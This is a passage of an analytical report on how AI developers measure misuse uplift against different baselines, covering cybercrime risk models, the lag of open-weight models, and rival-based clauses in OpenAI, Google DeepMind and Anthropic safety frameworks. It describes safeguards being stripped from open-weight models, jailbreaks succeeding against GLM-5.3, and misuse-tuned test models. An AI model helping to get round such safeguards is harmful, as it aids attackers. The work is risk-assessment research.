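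If only one developer had used it, the others' models would still have raised the novice's chance, and that developer's caution would have achieved much less. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many developers will follow the same rule. A moving baseline is a good estimate of what one company can achieve alone, but a poor guide for a regulator or for companies that can agree on a common standard.

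Koessler and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which companies also count in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release. Each company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to. In the constant-lag example, the leader could claim zero uplift by counting the models its rivals will have in six months. Even someone who accepts a moving baseline has good reason to limit it to tools that attackers can already use.

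### Publishing both figures

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. A developer could go further and publish the uplift over both a no-AI baseline and one that includes everything available today.

The earlier examples suggest that readers would learn a lot from the two numbers. In the four-baseline example, the developer would report 7 points over no AI and 2 points over open-weight models. The figures would be 10 and 1 for the tenth small release, and 21 and 3 for the leader in month 36. The no-AI figure would measure how much AI in general has raised the danger, and the second figure would measure how much of that increase the developer could still prevent by withholding its model.

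A developer that measures uplift over both no AI and today's tools still has to choose a baseline if it applies the same threshold to both figures. Giving an actor more tools shouldn't lower the chance of success, so the uplift over today's tools should never exceed the uplift over no AI. Adding safeguards when either figure crosses the threshold therefore amounts to using the no-AI baseline, and waiting until both cross amounts to using today's tools as the baseline.

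The second number matters only if it has its own threshold. For instance, a developer might add safeguards to any model whose uplift over no AI is at least 3 points, and delay release for outside review if its uplift over everything already available is more than 1 point. In the ten-release example, every model from the third onwards would get safeguards and none would be delayed. The 8% model in the four-baseline example would get safeguards and be delayed. Using both baselines seems better than using either alone, because the developer adds safeguards to every dangerous model and gives more attention to those that make the situation much worse.

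Measuring uplift over both no AI and today's tools would be expensive, because detecting small differences takes large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 8%, a trial needs about 140 people in each group, but for a rise from 6% to 8% it needs about 2,550. A developer would probably end up with a solid estimate of the uplift over no AI and a very uncertain estimate of the uplift over today's tools.

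Neither figure measures the total danger, which also depends on how many people attempt attacks and how much damage they do. Chen and Alaga also recommend that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. To know when that is, developers need estimates of the whole chain from attacker to damage. Researchers have begun to make these estimates for cyberattacks.

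### A baseline for cybercrime with negligible AI use

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, starts with the risk from attackers who don't use language models. Analysts estimate this risk from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and an expert in the field reviews the result. The analysts then estimate the same quantities for attackers who do use the models.

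Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculated:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting the files. They estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before, and multiplied the results. A small improvement at every step can therefore have a large effect. If AI raises the chance at each of five steps from 60% to 70%, the chance of completing all five more than doubles, from about 8% to 17%.

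The baseline assumes that attackers have either no AI or AI that gives them negligible benefit. Murray and colleagues make this precise with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). The baseline attacker's AI cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task in their analysis. They support this assumption by noting that most of their crime statistics came from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. As late as May 2024, GPT-4o could solve only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks.

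However, 12.5% is still above zero, and a criminal can have a chatbot write a convincing phishing email without solving hacking puzzles. The statistics may therefore include some attacks that AI had already made easier. If so, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift is too low.

Murray and colleagues then gave the imaginary attackers unrestricted access to the best AI of October 2025. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI coding agent could solve 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Covering all nine scenarios this way would have required thousands of estimates, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

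In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with AI was higher than the baseline. Neither low-skilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. All four factors in the formula contributed to the increases. The estimated risk rose significantly further when the team assumed an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task.

In the other two scenarios, the models did not indicate an increase, probably because of errors in the estimates. An attacker who finds AI unhelpful can stop using it, so access to AI should rarely reduce the risk by much, and the team had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Claude sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one, although the instructions said that an AI able to do the harder task could also do the easier one. One human expert gave a figure only a third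 as large as the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The choice of scenarios also means that "seven out of nine" is not an estimate of the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The size of the uplift is even less certain. For the ransomware scenario, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

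Their approach does make it easy to change the baseline. The same model produces a total for attackers without useful AI, for attackers with 2025 AI, and for attackers with a much more capable system. Subtracting either of the first two totals from the third gives the uplift over that baseline. This doesn't require another control group, but both results are only as good as the estimates behind them.

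### Does the size of the baseline change the conclusion?

Anterola and colleagues used a similar formula to estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview could do. Their baseline without AI was about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. But that figure, published in early 2026, estimates actual cybercrime, so like SaferAI's statistics, it may include some crimes in which the attackers used AI.

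They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals login details, they assumed 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assumed that AI would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts would succeed:

16 million attempts × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

All ten kinds add up to $67.9 billion of extra harm a year if anyone could use the model through a public service. The calculation counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. It also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI.

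Anterola and colleagues repeated the calculation with the low and high ends of the range for cybercrime, and for different kinds of access to the model. They compared the results with $1 billion a year, a reference point from California's SB 53. The table gives the extra harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion | Above $1 billion? |
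|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 | Yes, in all three |
| Anyone, through a public service | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 | Yes, in all three |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 | Yes, in all three |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 | No, in all three |
| The developer's own staff | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | No, in all three |

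No conclusion changes as the baseline grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This is less reassuring than it looks because the extra harm is always the same proportion of the baseline, so the low estimate is a fifth of the central one and the high estimate is twice the central one. A conclusion could change only if the central estimate were between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, and none of the central estimates falls in that range.

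The figure for vetted customers is the closest to $1 billion. The top of its range would exceed that amount if vetting let through about 1.6 times as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assumed. They had no measurements of how well vetting works, and chose the values themselves. For instance, they assumed that vetting would cut the harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level with public access, but the harm from states only to 9%. They describe the dollar figure as a target for auditors to check, not a settled result.

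The $1 billion comparison is also loose, because SB 53's figure refers to the damage from a single incident, whereas these totals add up a year of mostly small crimes. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and common malware. Even if better defences cancelled out that entire share, about $18 billion a year would remain.

The table varies the amount of cybercrime without AI. It doesn't vary the attackers' tools, so it cannot show whether a moving baseline would change the conclusion. Anterola and colleagues provide the numbers for a rough test elsewhere, in their totals for three levels of capability. They based these on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while earlier models never did. The extra harm from a publicly available model at each level, compared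 with no AI, is:

- $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the attack
- $55.9 billion for a model like GPT-5.5
- $67.9 billion for a model like Mythos Preview

Against the no-AI baseline, all three are so far above $1 billion that the threshold doesn't distinguish between them, as critics of fixed baselines would predict. If attackers already have a model like GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview's uplift falls to $12 billion, the difference between the two models' figures. That is less than a fifth of its uplift over the no-AI baseline, but still well above the threshold. If attackers already had Mythos Preview, a successor no more capable would fall below the threshold because its uplift would be zero.

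The conclusion would also change for a slightly better successor. In this model, each additional 10 percentage points of success on the simulated attack adds $3 billion of harm. A successor that completed the attack 63% of the time would add $0.9 billion, which is below the $1 billion threshold. After thirteen such improvements, AI would succeed 99% of the time and would have added $11.7 billion of harm, though no single release would have crossed the threshold.

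The $12 billion uplift over GPT-5.5 depends entirely on success in the simulation, because the assumptions about phishing and other simple crimes are the same for both models and cancel out. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate for the kind of attack simulated by multiplying the chances of completing each step, and got 8.4% instead of Mythos Preview's 60%. Using 8.4% would lower the uplift over no AI from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, which hardly matters for the decision. But it would eliminate the uplift over GPT-5.5, whose assumed success rate is 20%. The 8.4% and 20% come from different methods, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models, but it shows that uplift over a moving baseline depends much more on precise measurements than uplift over no AI does.

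The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose requires no baseline and uses none of these dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks also requires no baseline.

For biological weapons, they give no estimate of harm. They define the baseline for these weapons as an attacker's chance of success before generative AI, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate that chance from past attacks. Experts can estimate the chance of completing each step, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks. Changing this baseline therefore means replacing one set of expert judgements with another.

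## Open-weight models as tools the actor already has

Microsoft's framework explicitly includes open-weight models in the baseline, and any developer with a moving baseline has good reason to do the same. A closed model, which people can use only through a controlled service, can later drop out of the baseline because its developer can fix a weakness in the safeguards, ban a suspicious customer or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

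The actor doesn't have to accept an open-weight model's refusals, because people with the weights can change how the model behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model only as released, with its refusals intact, will therefore underestimate the baseline.

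### Having a model and being able to use it

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). That would fill the memory of about 19 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Renting is much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the price of a long run on a simulated network attack at about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But renting leaves a payment record, and the hosting company can watch for misuse. Someone who wants privacy has to wait for smaller models. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the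 best AI within a year (*Open-weight models*).

An open-weight model's usefulness also depends on the actor's skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run whatever they find, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI company. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users. A novice still has to know that such a version exists and pick a good one. Careless modification can damage a model's other abilities, and a novice who gets bad laboratory advice may not notice.

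These obstacles can greatly change the measured uplift. In the earlier example with four baselines, the new model raised a novice's chance of success to 8%, which is 2 points higher than with today's open-weight models and below the developer's 3-point threshold. Suppose that only one novice in five could find, run and make good use of an open-weight model, while all of them could use the new one through a website. The average chance without the new model is then 2% (a fifth of the novices at 6%, and the rest at 1%, their chance without AI), and the uplift is 6 points. The uplift stays below the threshold only if more than 80% of novices can use the open-weight models properly. Serious attackers would try harder than the average novice, but 80% is a lot to assume without evidence.

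### OpenAI's gpt-oss comparison

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with existing open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release, so they gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to what the model would add to existing technology. To estimate the worst case, they trained a version of gpt-oss for misuse and tested it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what a novice would achieve.

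In biology, they compared this version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get out of a closed model.

| Biology test | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
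| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Significantly better | Lower |
| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | About equal |

The version trained for misuse was therefore somewhat better at biology than the open-weight models people already had. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that its marginal risk was small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

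In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Every version of gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on hacking puzzles, and in simulated networks all the models scored zero unless they had hints. These results don't show how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models, but they supported release because even o3 was far from being able to carry out an attack.

The biological-risk case for releasing gpt-oss used two baselines. The first was the tools of 2021, against which OpenAI defines its High threshold. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below that threshold, and gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, so this argument didn't depend on whether other open-weight models existed. The second argument, from marginal risk, compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of 2025, and it would hold even if all of those models were dangerous. Both arguments had narrow margins. OpenAI had already begun treating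 ChatGPT agent as High in July, and gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

OpenAI's comparison put the other open-weight models at a disadvantage, because Wallace and colleagues did not prepare them for misuse as they had prepared gpt-oss. An attacker could have done so, so the true gap between gpt-oss and those models was probably smaller than the measured one. The baseline also changed during the work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, which used only DeepSeek R1-0528 to represent the other open-weight models.

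Özcan and colleagues objected that OpenAI's approach "may seem sensible, but it's based on a moving target". They added that it depended on OpenAI's internal framework and had no external oversight. Within weeks, they wrote, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each of those models could then become part of the baseline for the next release, although nobody had publicly shown that the model was safe.

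Wallace and colleagues had already partly conceded this. They wrote that developers of open-weight models should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't bring such models to High or Critical. They had also compared gpt-oss with a model below High, so the decision did not depend on the moving baseline alone. Their answer on oversight was weaker. SecureBio helped with the tests and other outside groups commented on the work, but OpenAI made the decision.

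### GLM-5.2 and refusals

Less than a year later, the open-weight models in the baseline were far more capable. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. On cyber and biology tasks, the model trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by no more than a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish running the cyber benchmark on it.

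The weaker model, GLM-5.2, was more useful to an actor who couldn't get around refusals. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos summed this up as "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A benchmark that records only ability would rank Opus 4.7 first and suggest that it adds something to GLM-5.2. On the cyber tasks that Opus 4.7 refused, it added nothing unless the actor could defeat its safeguards.

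SaferAI's result is consistent with GLM-5.2 refusing some requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison, which implies that they blocked some. The safeguards did allow help with developing cyberattacks. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, so the refusal rate matters mainly for people who use Z.ai's service or an unmodified copy.

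Other evaluators found a clear limit to what GLM-5.2 can do. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found it about as good as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty from novice to expert. It did worse on the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had often completed, keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. The security company Irregular found the same pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model often completed an early stage of an attack but solved none of the long challenges in one suite. AISI cautioned that a stall could reflect either a lack of hacking skill or trouble keeping a long plan going. A skilled human might be able to supply whichever is missing, but a novice probably could not.

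Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the difference. In August 2026, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They also found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on software flaws by itself.

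### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually state the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap in general ability at 93 days. Most other estimates from 2026 fall between these two.

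| Source and date | Ability | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

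Epoch AI's October figure differs from the one in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) partly because Epoch AI used an index of cybersecurity benchmarks, while Raschka used an index of general ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

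The leading open-weight model had also changed, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, after Epoch AI had published its estimate. Even when the models being compared stay the same, the gap depends on the date, because both estimates count back from the day of the analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, when the same Epoch AI scores would have given a gap of about five months.

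In CAISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than it did overall. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Whether open-weight models lag more in hacking or overall seems to depend on the tests and the models.

The length of the gap also doesn't show whether an open-weight model is good enough for a particular attack. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that there are probably "absolute breakpoints" at which an open model becomes useful, however far ahead the best closed model is. The participant was writing about programmers, but the same should apply to attackers. If an attack needs a score of 155 on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 is good enough, whether the best closed model scores 165 or 171.

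### What a closed model still adds, and for how long

In October 2026, the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171 on the same index. An actor with the means to run GLM-5.3 already had roughly the abilities of a closed model from the spring, including the ability to do most short hacking tasks, but lacked whatever abilities separate a model that scores 160 from one that scores 171. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will reach 171 around April or May 2027.

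Closed models probably keep their lead longest on tasks that take many steps in a row. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network attack, though AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also warned that it cannot predict from these results whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. It tested only cyber capabilities, so its figures shouldn't be applied to biology.

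Together, the estimates give a rough timetable for open-weight models to catch up with a new closed model. For the first three to seven months, none matches it. After that, anyone who owns or can rent data-centre hardware can run an equivalent model. Within about a year, anyone with a good consumer graphics card can too, if Epoch AI's 2025 finding still holds. Safeguards on the closed model can therefore delay an actor's access to its abilities, but they probably can't prevent it permanently unless developers stop releasing the weights of their best models.

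The benefit of the delay depends on how many actors can use the open-weight alternative. Suppose 20 novices a month attempt the attack in the earlier example, and an open-weight model matches the closed model's 8% after five months. Suppose also that the closed model's safeguards work perfectly, so novices are left with the baseline. If every novice can use open-weight models, the safeguards prevent 2 successful attacks in the first five months (2% of 100 attempts) and none afterwards. If only one novice in five can, the safeguards prevent 6 in the first five months. They then prevent about 8 more over the remaining seven months, for a total of 14 in the year, because the average novice's chance of success is still only 2.4% after the open-weight model has caught up. In this example, the number of attacks prevented depends much more on who can use open-weight models than on the length of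 the delay.

A delay also gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic used this window by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. Fasano and colleagues report that this early access uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw helps only once users have installed the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

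### A baseline for open-weight developers

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, proposes rules for the developers who create this part of the baseline. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai itself, which had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. They recommend comparing a new open-weight model with "existing tools and proprietary models", and consider its added risk minimal if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

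This baseline is wider than the one OpenAI emphasised for gpt-oss, because it treats closed models the same as open-weight ones. That makes sense if "accessible" refers to what an attacker can actually get, but much less sense if a closed model counts whenever it has the ability. Opus 4.7 could do SaferAI's cyber tasks but refused them, so an open-weight model that does them gives most actors a capability they didn't have. Tse and colleagues don't say how the comparison should treat a closed model's safeguards.

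They compensate elsewhere by arguing that an open-weight model should cross a risk threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a downloaded model has no monitoring and anyone can modify it. Developers should judge it by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it, as OpenAI tried to do.

How much testing a model needs, however, depends on how it compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for a model that exceeds them, standard tests for one that equals them, and simpler checks for one "well below the frontier". As closed models improve, this last group can include increasingly dangerous models. An open-weight model with Mythos Preview's abilities would have been at the frontier in April 2026 and could count as well below it a year or two later, without having become any safer. The framework's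 red lines, which describe unacceptable outcomes, would still apply, but a developer might not test the model thoroughly enough to learn that it had crossed one.

Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, developers would repeat the affected parts of an assessment after a material change to the model's training data, later training, architecture, ability to use tools or act as an agent, or method of release. These are all changes to the developer's own model, so neither a rival's release nor a new way of getting more out of old weights would trigger a new assessment. Tse and colleagues partly address this by separately recommending that developers periodically review whether gradual growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold, but they don't say how often.

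A repeat assessment is also less useful for an open-weight model. Microsoft can reassess a closed model after customers gain the ability to fine-tune it, and restrict or withdraw the model if the result is bad. If an open-weight model is found to be unacceptable after release, Tse and colleagues can only recommend measures elsewhere, such as action by the platforms that host it. They therefore suggest releasing risky models in stages, with vetted partners testing them before the public can download them, and give GLM-5.3 as an example.

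## Relaxing safeguards because a rival's model is already available

A developer can also compare its model with a rival's after its own has crossed a threshold. By then it accepts that its model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but it may argue that it can weaken them because another company already offers the same help without them. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic included provisions about the safeguards themselves.

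Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack without AI, and an 8% chance with either of two equally capable models if it has no safeguards. If one company releases its model unprotected and the novice uses it, the chance stays at 8% even if the other company's safeguards are perfect. Those safeguards still cost money and block some legitimate biologists. The argument for relaxing them holds here only because the novice knows about the unprotected model, can use it just as easily, and gains nothing from having both.

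### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI added its provision to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) has since confirmed that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The provision applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, such as biology, on four conditions:

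1. It must "rigorously confirm" that the situation has occurred. OpenAI does not explain what would count as confirmation, which could be difficult if the rival has built a model but not released it.
2. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

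The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but that limit depends on how protective the rival is. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still meet the requirement. The only other constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This could happen because the provision covers Critical models, but the four conditions would also have to be met. Such a release would depart greatly from OpenAI's normal rule, which is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

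OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Before it releases a High model, its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The group considers four factors, including the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI announcing an adjustment. The comparison might still become public, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

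### Google DeepMind's provision on security

Google DeepMind's provision mainly concerns security, the protection of model weights against theft. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in version 3.0 of its framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September. Version 3.0 still let Google adjust its recommended security levels if, for example, a model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

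This reasoning makes sense if the other model is open-weight, since a thief has little reason to steal what anyone can download. It is less convincing for a closed model. A chatbot on a public website is "publicly available", but a thief would still have to break into its owner's systems to get the weights. Google's stronger security would be pointless only if the thief could do that.

Google's provision doesn't include promises like OpenAI's to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google replaced version 3.0 of its framework with version 3.1 in April 2026, but it still considers rivals' publicly available models when judging the risk that remains after safeguards.

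### How Anthropic's exception grew and then disappeared

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a much broader exception, which it kept in the May 2025 version of its policy. If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards because its models would add little risk. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and there no longer had to be an emergency. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including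 its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate, but it did not promise to remain safer than the rival.

Version 3.4, the current policy, has no such exception. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit" to following alone. The effect depends on the danger. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. This is stricter than the 2025 policy, which could have allowed Anthropic to lower them because a rival was careless.

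For novel weapons, the plan falls well short of the recommendation. Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Its recommendation for the industry is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to reliably get around a model's safeguards or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. It now promises less from the start, and has committed to the higher standard only for some models and only in certain competitive situations:

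- If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one or loses the lead.
- If all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

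Both promises to delay apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One careless competitor with such a model would cancel both, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not commit to doing so.

### Who approves an argument from marginal risk

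Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for how the company compares its models with rivals' in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

Anthropic must disclose more if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Its Risk Report must then compare rivals' models and safeguards with Anthropic's and explain how the comparison affected the assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and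 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep it to its mission, must explicitly approve the report.

This procedure gives more people a say than OpenAI's four conditions do. But it does not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival, and it requires the extra disclosures only if Anthropic itself judges the risk to be high.

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic defined marginal risk as what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. It defined absolute risk as the level there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under the second definition, Anthropic cannot excuse its own practices by pointing to a worse company. However, the definition describes a hypothetical industry, so a low rating does not mean that the actual total is low. Suppose there are five developers, and each developer like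 Anthropic adds 0.01 expected attacks a year. Absolute risk is then 0.05 expected attacks a year. If four of the five are like Anthropic but the fifth has no safeguards and adds one expected attack a year, the actual total is 1.04.

Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI and for known weapons, and "low" with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the original version of the section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

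In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report again covers both absolute and marginal risk. In the August report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before, and biological risk as low but not negligible.

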